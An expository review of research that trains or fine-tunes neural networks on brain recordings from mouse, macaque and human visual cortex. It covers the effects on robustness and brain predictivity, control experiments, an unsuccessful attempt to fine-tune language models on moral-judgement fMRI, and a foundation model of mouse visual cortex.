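The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors on very similar images matter most. A network similarity of 0.8 against a target of 0.9 adds about 14 times as much to the loss as a similarity of 0 against a target of 0.1. Li and colleagues averaged the similarities from five layers, using weights that the network learned, rather than deciding in advance which layer should match V1. In most runs, almost all the weight ended up on one early layer.

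They then added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the co-trained network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained only to classify. Guessing would give 10%. Robustness rose steadily as the researchers increased α. On clean images, the co-trained network was slightly less accurate than the network trained only to classify.

To find out where the gain came from, Li and colleagues replaced the neural target. In one control they shuffled the similarity matrix, so that the values no longer belonged to the right pairs of images. In another they took the similarities from VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, using a layer that earlier work had found to resemble V1. With either target, the network was somewhat more robust to noise than with no target, but less robust than with the neural target. A third replacement, similarities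 computed directly from the recordings without the predictive model, gave no comparable gain.

The raw recordings probably failed as a target because they were noisy. The target that worked came from a small CNN fitted to mouse V1, so some of what the larger network learned could have come from the small network's design or from the images, rather than from the neurons.

Li and colleagues also measured the smallest adversarial perturbation that changed the network's answer, so a larger value means a more robust network. They measured size both as the largest change to any pixel and as the overall change across the image, and report these medians:

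| Target of the similarity loss | Largest change to a pixel | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Random similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, from the predictive model | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The neural target did best on both measures, but training on random similarities produced about half as much improvement, so a good part of the gain came from having a second goal of almost any kind. The improvement was also small by engineering standards. A network trained specifically to resist changes to individual pixels withstood perturbations more than eight times as large (0.029), although it did worse on measures its training had not targeted.

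### Macaque V1 and common distortions

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used the other form of the loss. They recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques while the animals viewed about 24,000 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse study, they fitted a predictive model to the recordings. They then used it to predict V1 responses to all 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, so that each image had both a label and predicted responses.

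A version of VGG-19 then learned to produce both. The researchers attached the readout for the neurons to a layer about a third of the way through the network, so only the layers up to that point served both goals. Instead of fixing α by hand, they let training set the balance, minimising

L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

where σ_c and σ_n are numbers that the network learns along with its weights. The ratio σ_c²/(2σ_n²) takes the place of α. A large σ reduces the influence of its goal, and the logarithms stop the network from escaping both goals by making the two σs enormous.

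Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 common kinds of distortion that it had not been trained on. It outperformed the ordinary classifier on nine of them, mostly forms of noise, blur and digital artefact, but not on weather effects such as snow and fog. Averaged over all 14, its accuracy was 118% of the ordinary classifier's. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 49% to 46%, so the gain did not come from better classification in general.

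Shuffling the predicted responses across images removed the benefit, leaving a score of 98%. Unlike in the mouse study, the raw recordings did help, giving 109%. Safarani and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to noise and to the images with real responses, which were fewer and did not come from Tiny ImageNet. The macaque result therefore depends less on the predictive model than the mouse result does.

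Across networks trained with different mixtures of the two goals, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after controlling for accuracy on clean images. The relation was about 200 times steeper with real responses than with shuffled ones. This trend is better evidence than a comparison between two networks, because it shows that robustness rises with the quality of the match.

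In another experiment in the same study, Safarani and colleagues made a network robust by training it on distorted images. They then fitted a readout from its early layers to the V1 recordings and used the readout to generate responses to clean images. A new network, co-trained on those responses using only clean images, became nearly as robust as the first. Robustness can therefore pass from one system to another through responses to clean images, even if it didn't originate in a brain. The experiment showed that the method could work, as intended. But it also means that when a co-trained network becomes robust, we can conclude that its target contained robust features, but not that only a brain could have supplied them.

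### What shuffled data can rule out

A shuffled target attaches realistic values to the wrong images. If it works as well as the real target, the benefit came from the general statistics of the data or from having a second goal at all. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) found something close to this for ordinary classification accuracy in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*. They matched an early layer of a small CNN to similarities from V1 in anaesthetised macaques, using 270 photographs and 392 neurons recorded over ten sessions. The network classified new images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, slightly more accurately than one trained without the neural target.

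Federer and colleagues then shuffled each neuron's responses independently across the images. This preserved how often each neuron fired strongly or weakly but destroyed any relation to what the monkeys had seen. Training on the shuffled data improved accuracy almost as much as training on the real data. With either target, 23.9% of the networks' errors were sensible ones that stayed within a broad group of categories, such as mistaking one small mammal for another. The figure was 23.7% when the target was random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data, and 22.8% with no target.

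In this experiment, a network could gain nearly all the benefit of the recordings without learning what any neuron responded to. Federer and colleagues suggest that the network mainly learns a useful distribution of activity from the target. They also tried matching deeper layers to recordings from V4 and IT, but accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network. They don't conclude that recordings from these higher areas can't help, because they had not searched for the best settings and the data came from another laboratory, which had processed them differently.

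The robustness gains in the mouse and macaque studies are more specific, since shuffling reduced the gain in the mouse study and eliminated it in the macaque study. The pairing of images with responses evidently matters. But V1 responses depend on the image, so correctly paired responses provide information about the images as well as about the brain. Shuffling removes both kinds of information, so it cannot show whether another sensible description of the images, computed without a brain, would have worked just as well. The VGG-19 control in the mouse study addressed this question, but with only one layer of one network. Li and colleagues described identifying which aspect of the neural representation was responsible as the most important question their work left open.

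### A target made from pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, compared the V1 similarities from the mouse study with a much simpler measure, the similarity between the images' pixels. They treated each image as a list of pixel values, subtracted the mean, and computed the cosine similarity between lists. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.83, so a linear relation with pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variation in the V1 target.

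If pixel similarity resembles the target so closely, it might be able to replace it. Attias and colleagues kept Li and colleagues' loss function, network and images, and changed only the target. Plain pixel similarity helped somewhat with random noise and with one type of adversarial attack, but not with another. They then tried a cruder version, with a threshold *T*:

- Sᵢⱼ = 1 if the pixel similarity is above *T*
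- Sᵢⱼ = −1 if it is below −*T*
- Sᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

(Arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1, so in practice they used values just short of these.) In the main experiments *T* was 0.8, so the network must represent two images with a pixel similarity of 0.85 almost identically, and two with a similarity of 0.6 or 0.1 as unrelated. Adding a little noise to a photograph barely changes its pixels, so this training pushes the network to treat the noisy and original versions as the same image. Attias and colleagues found that most of the effect occurred in the earliest convolutional layer.

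The thresholded target made the network about as robust as the neural target did, to random noise and to the two types of attack. Neither target helped against a further attack called SimBA. This shared failure strengthens the case that the targets work in a similar way, because two unrelated sources of robustness would be less likely to fail against the same attack. Attias and colleagues used 5,000 images for the pixel target in most experiments, but even 100 gave a meaningful improvement.

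Li and colleagues' network is robust, and its target did come from mouse V1. But a single-threshold rule applied to pixels has the same effect, so the robustness is not evidence that the network acquired anything particular to V1. This control is more informative than shuffling because it keeps the information about the images and removes only the brain data.

Plain pixel similarities did not match the V1 similarities in improving robustness, so the V1 similarities must contain something useful that raw pixels lack. This may be their wider range of values, which Attias and colleagues note, since thresholding also pushes pixel similarities apart. The comparison is limited because Attias and colleagues chose the threshold and α for their effect on robustness, and tested only attacks that do not use the network's internal weights, whereas Li and colleagues had used attacks that do. Equally robust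 networks can also differ internally. The network trained on V1 similarities might still predict mouse neurons better than the one trained on pixels, and a robustness test would not show this.

Attias and colleagues also didn't test the macaque result. Safarani and colleagues got that result by matching the responses of individual neurons rather than similarities, and they used a different species, a different network and a wider range of distortions. A pixel target might reproduce those gains too, but the mouse experiment doesn't show that it would. A pixel target seems less likely to work for higher visual areas, where responses to an object change little when it moves or changes size, even though the pixels change a lot.

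### Coarse structure as an explanation

Pixel similarity between photographs depends mostly on their broad layout of light and dark (low spatial frequencies), because that is where photographs vary most. Random noise and many adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail (high spatial frequencies), so a network that relies on coarse structure should be less affected by them. This could explain why both the V1 target and the pixel target work.

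In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested the account on the networks from both the mouse and the macaque studies. They made hybrid images that combined the low frequencies (coarse structure) of one photograph with the high frequencies (fine detail) of another, and adjusted the cutoff between them until the network was equally likely to name either photograph. For the ordinary ResNet-18, this cutoff was 0.53 of the maximum frequency. For the network trained with mouse data, it was 0.37, so that network needed much less of the coarse photograph's detail to recognise it. The macaque data produced a smaller shift, from 0.43 to 0.38.

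Networks that engineers had made robust without brain data showed the same preference for coarse structure. Blurring every image before it entered a ResNet-18 also improved robustness to both adversarial perturbations and common distortions. For the mouse network, the pixel control and the frequency analysis both indicate that most of the benefit could come from a general preference for coarse structure, which has many possible sources.

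The macaque network is harder to explain in this way. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy images from the activity of its matched layer, limiting the total contrast so that the reconstruction had to favour whatever the layer was most sensitive to. The reconstructions emphasised edges and the conspicuous parts of a scene. When the researchers instead gave the original noisy image the same mixture of frequencies as its reconstruction, the background was noisier and the edges were weaker. The network had apparently learned more than a preference for coarse structure, although the researchers stress that they found only a correlation between its sensitivity to conspicuous regions and its robustness.

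More robust networks tend to resemble the brain more closely, even when they aren't trained on recordings. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks prefer lower spatial frequencies than ordinary ones, as V1 neurons do, and predict V1 better. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared many vision networks and found that standard measures of how well a network recognises unusual images were poor guides to how well it predicted visual cortex. Robustness to adversarial attack was the only measure that predicted neural accuracy on naturalistic images. Robustness is therefore a reasonable clue that a network will predict the brain well, but not that it shares the brain's mechanism, because a shared preference for coarse structure would produce the same association. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a network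 categorises images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

### Higher areas of the human brain

Training on higher visual areas is one way to test the pixel explanation. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026), which briefly reviews this literature, reports that Dapello and colleagues aligned a network with macaque IT and found that this improved its agreement with human behaviour and its robustness to adversarial attack. Human fMRI lets researchers compare areas within one study.

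Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, made that comparison with data from one participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each of seven regions, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), they trained a model on 8,859 images to predict the region's responses. They then trained a separate ResNet-18 for each region to match those predictions while learning to classify photographs into 50 categories. The loss compared the predicted responses with the output of a readout attached just before the classification layer, so the brain data affected almost the whole network.

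All seven networks were more robust to adversarial perturbations than the controls. The benefit grew along the visual hierarchy, from V1 and V2 to V4, then three later regions, and finally TO. Shao and colleagues found a similar order in three other participants. The networks trained on later regions also relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture, as people do. Training on shuffled responses from V1 or TO, or on the outputs of an untrained predictive model, gave no such benefit. The untrained model is a useful addition to shuffling because its outputs depend on the image but contain no brain data. However, its random filters are a poor substitute for a well-chosen description of the images.

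The ranking of the regions is evidence against pixel similarity as a general explanation. If the benefit came from resemblance to the pixels, V1 should have helped at least as much as TO. However, TO also had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictive model, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. The mouse study showed how much the quality of the target matters, so part of the ranking may reflect better data rather than better representations. TO's top rank is also surprising because the region is best known for responding to motion.

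A preference for coarse structure does not seem to explain these networks either. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured which spatial frequencies each network relied on. The more robust networks relied more on low frequencies and on a narrow middle band that people need to recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on the middle band correlated with robustness at 0.98, which looks like strong evidence that relying on this band makes a network robust.

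The researchers then induced each preference directly, without brain data. They scrambled all the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, so that only the chosen band remained informative. Networks trained to prefer the middle band relied on it more but became less robust. Networks trained to prefer low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-trained networks. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. Frequency preference therefore does not appear to produce robustness in these networks, despite the correlation of 0.98 between them.

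This conflicts in part with the finding that blurring makes networks robust. Shao and colleagues point out that a fixed blur at the network's input also interferes with the calculations an attacker uses to find a perturbation, which may make the blur look more protective than it is. The evidence also comes from different species, with the strongest support for the frequency account coming from mouse V1 and the strongest evidence against it from networks trained on data from human visual areas.

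The 2026 study also compared the networks' representations with the participant's fMRI responses. Inducing a frequency preference barely increased representational similarity to V1, V4 or TO. The brain-trained networks were clearly more similar to the regions they were trained to match, but this shows only that the training worked.

The higher areas may help because of how they group images. In later work that the 2026 study describes, Shao and colleagues found that brain-trained networks kept images of the same category closer together and made the categories easier to separate. They also trained networks on only some coarse properties of this human arrangement, without the detailed responses, and this was enough to reproduce the pattern of robustness gains. As in the pixel experiment, a much simpler target had a similar effect to the full recordings, but here that target still came from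 human brains. Category labels might supply a similar arrangement without any recordings. Training a network on a label-based target, matched in quality to the one from TO, would show whether the human data add anything to robustness that the labels do not.

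## Fine-tuning trained networks on brain data

The co-training studies aimed mainly at robustness, whereas researchers who fine-tune an already trained network usually want it to predict the brain better. For years they could do this without brain data, because networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict visual cortex better, but improving object recognition now improves those predictions very little.

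### The plateau in task-optimised networks

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 networks from scratch. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Because they controlled the training, they could separate the effect of a network's size from the effect of its training images. They scored each network on recordings from macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates.

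The neural score followed the curve

S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where C is the computation spent on training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a perfect score is 1. The second term is the remaining distance to the plateau. Ten times the computation multiplies that distance by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69, so each tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, but the score never passes 0.48.

The curve for behaviour was S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06), which has no plateau below a perfect score. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger networks and datasets might be enough to match human object recognition, but not to produce better models of the ventral stream. The claim about object recognition is optimistic, since a behavioural score of 0.9 would take more than 10³⁰ operations on their curve. The evidence for a neural plateau is stronger, because networks of many designs were already levelling off.

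Adding training images raised the scores more than adding weights did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the computation, it is best to train a network twice as large on about five times as many images. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the curve, and training on handwritten digits barely changed the score. Architecture made a large difference only when training images were scarce.

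Gokce and colleagues later found the same levelling off across eight datasets. Besides macaque recordings and fMRI, these included electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of the brain's currents. Both methods track activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. Much larger networks, some of them trained without labels or on captioned images, levelled off at similar scores. Noise in the recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had corrected the scores for it. They suggest that the limit lies in what networks learn from image tasks, and fine-tuning on brain data is an attempt to add what those tasks leave out.

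### Training through a frozen readout

Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned their networks in four steps:

1. They took a network trained on ImageNet and assigned to each brain region the layer that predicted it best.
2. They fitted a ridge-regression readout from that layer to each person's or monkey's responses, and then froze the readout.
3. They trained the network itself, alternating batches of images from the neuroscience experiment with batches of labelled ImageNet photographs.
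4. They fitted new readouts to the changed network and tested its predictions on held-out images. They tested the original network in the same way.

For a batch B of images from the experiment, the error is

L_neural = (1/|B|) Σₓ Σᵣₛ (1/pᵣₛ) ‖yᵣₛ(x) − ŷᵣₛ(x)‖²

where yᵣₛ(x) lists the measured responses of region *r* in subject *s* to image *x*, ŷᵣₛ(x) lists the predictions, and pᵣₛ is the number of voxels or recording sites in the region. Dividing by pᵣₛ stops large regions from dominating. Training minimises a weighted sum of this error and the ordinary classification error.

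Because the readout is frozen, training can reduce the prediction error only by changing the network's features. Suppose the readout multiplies a feature by 0.5, and its prediction for some voxel and image is 0.2 too low. Raising that feature by 0.4 for that image would correct the error. The same weights process every image, so training favours changes that help with many images. If the readout could also adapt, it could correct part of the error and leave the features much as they were.

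Fitting new readouts to both the original and the fine-tuned network after training makes the comparison fair. Each network then has the best readout the data allow, so a gain has to come from features that the original network lacked or that were hard for a linear readout to use.

The changes to the weights have to be small. Gokce and colleagues made 20 passes through the brain data with a low learning rate, which limits how far each step moves the weights. When they made 100 passes at a rate fifty times higher, average predictivity fell by 0.058. On the dataset used for fine-tuning it fell by 0.16, so the network had become worse at predicting new responses of the kind it was trained on.

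### A small gain that transfers

Most of the experiments used ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S separately on six of the eight datasets and tested each resulting network on all eight.

Fine-tuning raised ViT-S's average neural predictivity from 0.529 to 0.535, closing a little over 1% of the distance to the noise ceiling. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, even though the training included ImageNet batches to protect it. Accuracy fell with every dataset the researchers used. ViT-L, a larger transformer, improved from 0.539 to 0.547, so even before fine-tuning it predicted the brain better than the fine-tuned ViT-S. A transformer of intermediate size gained less than either.

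The gain is small but extends to recordings not used in training. Predictivity rose by an average of 0.011 when the fine-tuning and test data came from the same dataset, 0.006 on other datasets recorded with the same method, and 0.005 on datasets recorded with a different method. The largest gains on other datasets were about 0.01 to 0.02. In one case, fine-tuning on NSD helped more with an EEG dataset than with another fMRI dataset. The gains on other datasets show that the networks learned more than the quirks of one scanner or one group of people.

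The exception was a very noisy EEG dataset. Fine-tuning on it slightly lowered average predictivity. With the other five, predictivity kept rising as the researchers added brain data, without leveling off. This suggests that larger datasets would help further, although some of the trend may reflect longer training, since 20 passes through a larger dataset involve more updates to the weights.

Gokce and colleagues also shuffled the responses so that they no longer matched the images. Predictivity then dropped on both the training dataset and others, so the wrong targets seem to have damaged the network's features. The gains from unshuffled responses therefore depend on the correct pairing but, as in the co-training studies, shuffling can't show whether they depend on brain data in particular.

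Responses from higher visual areas helped more than responses from early ones, in both the macaque and the fMRI data. Higher areas may supply more general information about images, which would carry over better to new experiments. Gokce and colleagues also point to a simpler explanation. They applied each region's error at the layer assigned to that region, so the error for an early area changed only the early layers, and later layers could partly undo the effect. The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the information in a region's responses and how much from the layer where its error was applied.

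Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a compact correction to some of them, achieved most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. With one shared setting, it raised predictivity by 0.0042 on average, compared with 0.0059 for full fine-tuning, and it did better than full fine-tuning in 21 of the 48 combinations of training and test data. Fine-tuning at this scale seems to adjust the network's existing features more than it builds new ones.

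### More data for the readout

The largest gains in the same study came from fitting the readout on more images without changing the network. Each doubling of the number of images raised predictivity by roughly the same amount. The fitted curves level off at about 0.8 for NSD and above 0.9 for the largest macaque dataset. For the other fMRI dataset, the two EEG datasets and MEG, the curves reach the noise ceiling, but only when extrapolated far beyond the data.

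Switching from the linear readout to the flexible one that shares parameters across people also raised the average score over six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527. That gain is nearly twice the average gain from fine-tuning ViT-S.

These results also change how the plateau can be interpreted. Gokce and colleagues measured it with a fixed amount of data for each readout, so part of the networks' apparent limit is a limit on how well a readout can be fitted to the available recordings. A network may already contain a feature that helps predict a voxel's response, but there may be too few images to find the right weight for it.

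### Do convolutional networks benefit?

Gokce and colleagues also fine-tuned two CNNs, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-S, with much weaker results than for ViT-S, a transformer. When they compared architectures dataset by dataset, both CNNs gained little or no predictivity and often lost some. Yet they later write that both CNNs and the larger transformers show the "same directional pattern" as ViT-S, with predictivity rising and accuracy falling.

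The paper does not discuss how the two statements fit together. Both can be true if the CNNs' average over all datasets rose very slightly while many individual datasets showed no change or a loss. In that case, fine-tuning raised the average in every architecture, but only the transformers gained enough to matter, and the CNNs lost some accuracy while their average barely improved.

Gokce and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt more readily because convolution builds in stronger assumptions about images. The training settings may also have contributed, since the researchers explored learning rates and training lengths on ViT-S, and other settings might have suited the CNNs better. A CNN's predictions can also improve without brain data. In the same study, a 152-layer ResNet fine-tuned only to resist adversarial perturbations predicted the brain better than the ordinary version.

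A different training goal produced clearer gains in an older CNN. Mulrooney and Brockmeier (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Fine-tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex*, fine-tuned AlexNet on NSD. They made one copy for each region in each hemisphere of each person's brain, 280 in all. Training a copy to predict the voxels directly led to overfitting, so they used contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

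In Mulrooney and Brockmeier's version, a matching pair is an image and the brain response it evoked, and a mismatched pair is that response and a different image. Small added layers convert the network's output and the voxel pattern into lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. The network therefore only has to make the right image stand out from the others, rather than reproduce each voxel's exact value, including noise. They then compressed the features of one AlexNet layer to 1,000 dimensions and fitted ordinary ridge readouts to them.

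The fine-tuned networks predicted V1, V2, V3 and V4 better than the original AlexNet. With a new readout for each person, they also mostly worked for predicting the same region in other people. For some people, a network fine-tuned on someone else's data predicted responses better than one fine-tuned on their own, perhaps because their own data were noisier. In a second fMRI dataset, recorded at lower resolution, networks fine-tuned on one NSD participant improved predictions for eight of nine new people, by 7% on average.

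These gains were in early areas, whereas Gokce and colleagues found that data from higher areas were more useful for training. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Mulrooney and Brockmeier measured how well a network fine-tuned on V1 predicts V1, while Gokce and colleagues averaged over many regions and recording methods. A network can improve at predicting V1 without doing much better on that average.

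Mulrooney and Brockmeier also trained new classification layers on top of their fine-tuned networks for three image collections, including ImageNet. Accuracy was lower than with the original AlexNet, and it fell more for networks fine-tuned on early visual areas than for those fine-tuned on later ones. This is expected, because features that closely describe V1's responses to edges are less suited to naming objects.

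### A network for each person

Lu, Wang and Golomb (2024) used EEG to fine-tune CORnet-S, a CNN modelled on the ventral stream. Its four stages are named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and signals pass through each of the last three more than once. Lu and colleagues called the fine-tuned networks ReAlnets, short for "representational alignment". Their study, *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment*, appeared in *Communications Biology* in 2026.

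The EEG came from ten people, who each viewed 16,540 training images four times, for a tenth of a second per viewing. Lu and colleagues made one network per person. They attached a small encoder to each of the four stages, joined the encoders' outputs, and used them to predict the EEG. The target for each image was 340 numbers, the voltages at 17 electrodes at 20 moments in the first 200 milliseconds. Because all four stages contributed to one prediction, the researchers did not have to decide which stage should match which brain area.

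The loss was the classification error plus 100 times the EEG error, which itself had two parts. One was the mean squared difference between predicted and real EEG. The other was a contrastive term,

L_cont = 1 − r_same + r_different

where r_same is the average correlation between predicted and real EEG for the same image, and r_different is the average for different images. If the two correlations are 0.8 and 0.5, the term is 0.7. A network that predicted the same typical wave for every picture would have equal correlations and score 1, however realistic the wave looked.

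After training, Lu and colleagues discarded the EEG predictions and measured representational similarity directly, using 200 new images from categories absent from the training set, each shown 80 times. Each of the ten networks resembled the EEG of the person it was trained on more closely than the original CORnet did, and on average the improvement appeared in all four stages. At the moment of greatest similarity, the correlation rose by up to 0.06, or up to 40% of its original value, so the similarity was low to begin with. If both figures describe the same stage, it rose from about 0.15 to 0.21.

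The gain carried over to other people and to another recording method. A ReAlnet matched the EEG of the other nine people better than CORnet did, though not as well as it matched the person it was trained on. The ReAlnets also matched fMRI responses from three further people better than CORnet did, with some exceptions. Across the ten ReAlnets, improvement on EEG and improvement on fMRI had a correlation of 0.92.

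When Lu and colleagues paired images with the wrong EEG, or scrambled each recording in time, the networks' similarity to EEG did not rise significantly and their similarity to fMRI fell. Removing the squared-error term had the same effect. Without the contrastive term, similarity to EEG rose as much as with the full loss, but similarity to fMRI rose less.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The ReAlnets averaged higher than CORnet on two tests of how closely a network's recognition performance matches people's (p = 0.02). But Lu and colleagues tried four weights for the EEG error, and only the one used for this result gave a significant behavioural gain. Correcting for four attempts would raise the p-value to about 0.09. When they applied the method to ResNet-18, the average behavioural gain was not significant. A single CORnet trained on all ten people's EEG together became more similar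 to brain responses to natural images, but matched people's behaviour slightly less well than the original. Lu and colleagues think that tuning to an individual may be important for matching behaviour, but it is also possible that the behavioural gain is not robust.

### The same method with fMRI

In *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, Lu and Wang (2025) adapted the method to fMRI data from three people, who had each viewed 1,200 photographs five times. They compressed the voxel responses in each person's visual cortex into 1,024 numbers per image and trained a separate network for each person to predict those numbers.

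One control, a CORnet fine-tuned on the same photographs with the weight of the brain error set to zero, shows what the extra training does without brain data. On natural images, the brain-trained networks were on average over 10% more similar to the person's own fMRI responses, and 43% more in the best case. In V4 and in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a human region that responds to objects, one or two comparisons favoured the original CORnet, but the brain-trained networks still beat the control.

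The fit of Lu and Wang's networks also improved on fMRI from five other people and on EEG from ten. In LOC, however, the networks were less similar to the five new people's responses than the original CORnet was, and the control was the least similar. Some of their advantage over the control in LOC may therefore come from brain data limiting the damage done by further training on a small set of images.

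Lu and Wang suggest that early visual areas dominated the training because they contain more voxels. This would explain why the gains in fMRI similarity were more reliable there than in LOC. At the setting they report, the networks' similarity to human choices did not differ significantly from CORnet's, so the gain in similarity to the brain did not extend to behaviour.

The zero-weight control also helps to explain the loss of accuracy. Many of the photographs in both studies had no ImageNet label, so the researchers used the original CORnet's answers as labels. ImageNet accuracy fell about as much in networks fine-tuned without the brain error as in those fine-tuned with it. In these studies, the substitute labels, or the extra training in general, seem to have caused most of the loss. This can't fully explain the loss in ViT-S, which kept training on correctly labelled ImageNet photographs.

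Both studies looked for changes in what the last stage represents, using 49 properties of objects derived from people's judgements of similarity. Properties related to food, man-made objects and electronics became more prominent after training on either EEG or fMRI. When Lu and colleagues removed all food images from the EEG training set, the food-related property was still stronger than in CORnet, though by less. The change therefore doesn't depend on training with more pictures of food. But networks trained on scrambled EEG also showed some of these changes, so not all of them reflect information about each image in the brain recordings.

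### Why the reported gains differ

Much of the gap between the 40% gain and the gain of about 1% comes from how the researchers measured improvement. Gokce and colleagues report an average over all datasets, regions and people, whereas the 40% is the largest improvement in any stage when similarity peaked. The 40% is also relative to a low starting value. The raw change was 0.06, which is much closer to the 0.01 or 0.02 of the best transfers in the larger study.

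The two measures also respond to different changes. If fine-tuning only strengthens a feature that a layer already has, representational similarity can rise sharply, while a newly fitted readout predicts brain activity about as well as before. This kind of reweighting therefore raises the score in the ReAlnet studies but mostly doesn't in the test that Gokce and colleagues used. Reweighting adds no information, though it may still make the network's representation more brain-like.

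It is unlikely to account for everything. Lu and colleagues' EEG-trained networks scored significantly higher than CORnet on Brain-Score, where several tests fit a readout. The overall score also includes behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the improvement in neural predictivity.

Other differences in design could also help explain the different results. Each ReAlnet was trained on one person's brain data and improved most for that person, while Gokce and colleagues pooled people within each dataset. The networks also differed in architecture and strength of training. Scoring the ReAlnets and the fine-tuned ViT-S on the same images, with both representational similarity and new readouts, would show how much of the difference in results remains.

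### Fine-tuning language models on moral judgements

The same idea has been tried on language models, with less success. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) hoped to use brain data to make models handle moral questions more as people do, which they thought might help align AI systems with people. They used fMRI from people who read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions were. They fine-tuned four language models, from BERT-base to the larger DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to answer commonsense moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, or to do both. After 450 training runs, they found that fine-tuning did not significantly improve the models' predictions of held-out brain activity. DeBERTa's average correlation was 0.271 before fine-tuning, 0.273 after training on both kinds of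 data together, and 0.237 after training on fMRI and then ETHICS. Adding fMRI did not consistently improve accuracy on the moral questions either. BERT-large averaged 62% with the brain data and 59% without, while DeBERTa averaged 53% with and 64% without, and results varied widely between runs. Predictions for brain regions linked to moral reasoning were no better than for visual regions, which were included as a control. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the field needs more recordings of people making moral judgements. Their result shows that this dataset and training method did not work, but it is only weak evidence against the idea itself.

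## Networks trained on mouse neurons, tested on new images and examined inside

Most of the fine-tuning studies had few recordings to train on, and many used signals that blend the activity of large numbers of neurons. Researchers can record from far more individual neurons in mice. They breed mice whose neurons contain a protein that glows when the cell is active, fit a window in the skull, and film thousands of neurons at once with a two-photon microscope. The mouse V1 data that made image classifiers more robust were recorded on this scale.

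Recordings of single neurons allow sharper tests than fMRI. If half of a voxel's neurons respond to vertical edges and half to horizontal ones, a model that treats them all as insensitive to orientation could predict the voxel perfectly and still be wrong about every neuron. Recording the individual neurons would expose the mistake. Researchers can also find the same neuron on another day, use new images to test a network's prediction about it, and later examine its shape and connections under an electron microscope. The main weakness is the slow sampling rate. In the largest study described here, the recording microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second, so the data reveal little about the timing of individual spikes.

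### One core for many mice

In AI, a foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to new tasks. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, applied the idea to mouse visual cortex, with new mice in place of new tasks. Their network takes in video and has four parts:

- The perspective module uses the mouse's eye position to work out how the picture on the screen falls on the retina.
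- The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a signal about how alert the mouse is.
- The core does most of the processing. It begins with an encoder, a stack of convolutional layers whose filters extend over time as well as space. A recurrent stage follows, which carries information from one moment to the next.
- The readout predicts each neuron's activity from the core's final features at one position in the image.

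If **h** lists the core's 512 features at a neuron's position, the predicted activity is

r = exp(**h**·**w** + b)

where **w** holds the neuron's 512 weights and b is a constant. The exponential keeps the prediction positive. Training adjusts all four parts together to minimise the sum of r − y log r over all neurons and moments, where y is the measured activity. Each term is smallest when r equals y, but an error of a given size costs less when activity is high. This suits neurons, whose spike counts vary more when they fire more. It made the network 9.6% more accurate than training on squared error did, whereas removing the perspective or modulation module cost less than 3%. On recordings from an earlier study, the network was 25 to 46% more accurate than the previous best model of mouse responses to video.

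Wang and colleagues trained a shared core on eight mice, using over 900 minutes of responses to natural video from about 66,000 neurons in V1 and five higher visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted the other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete network on each new mouse alone. The single-mouse networks needed over an hour of video to pass a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 across neurons in all four mice, while the networks with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

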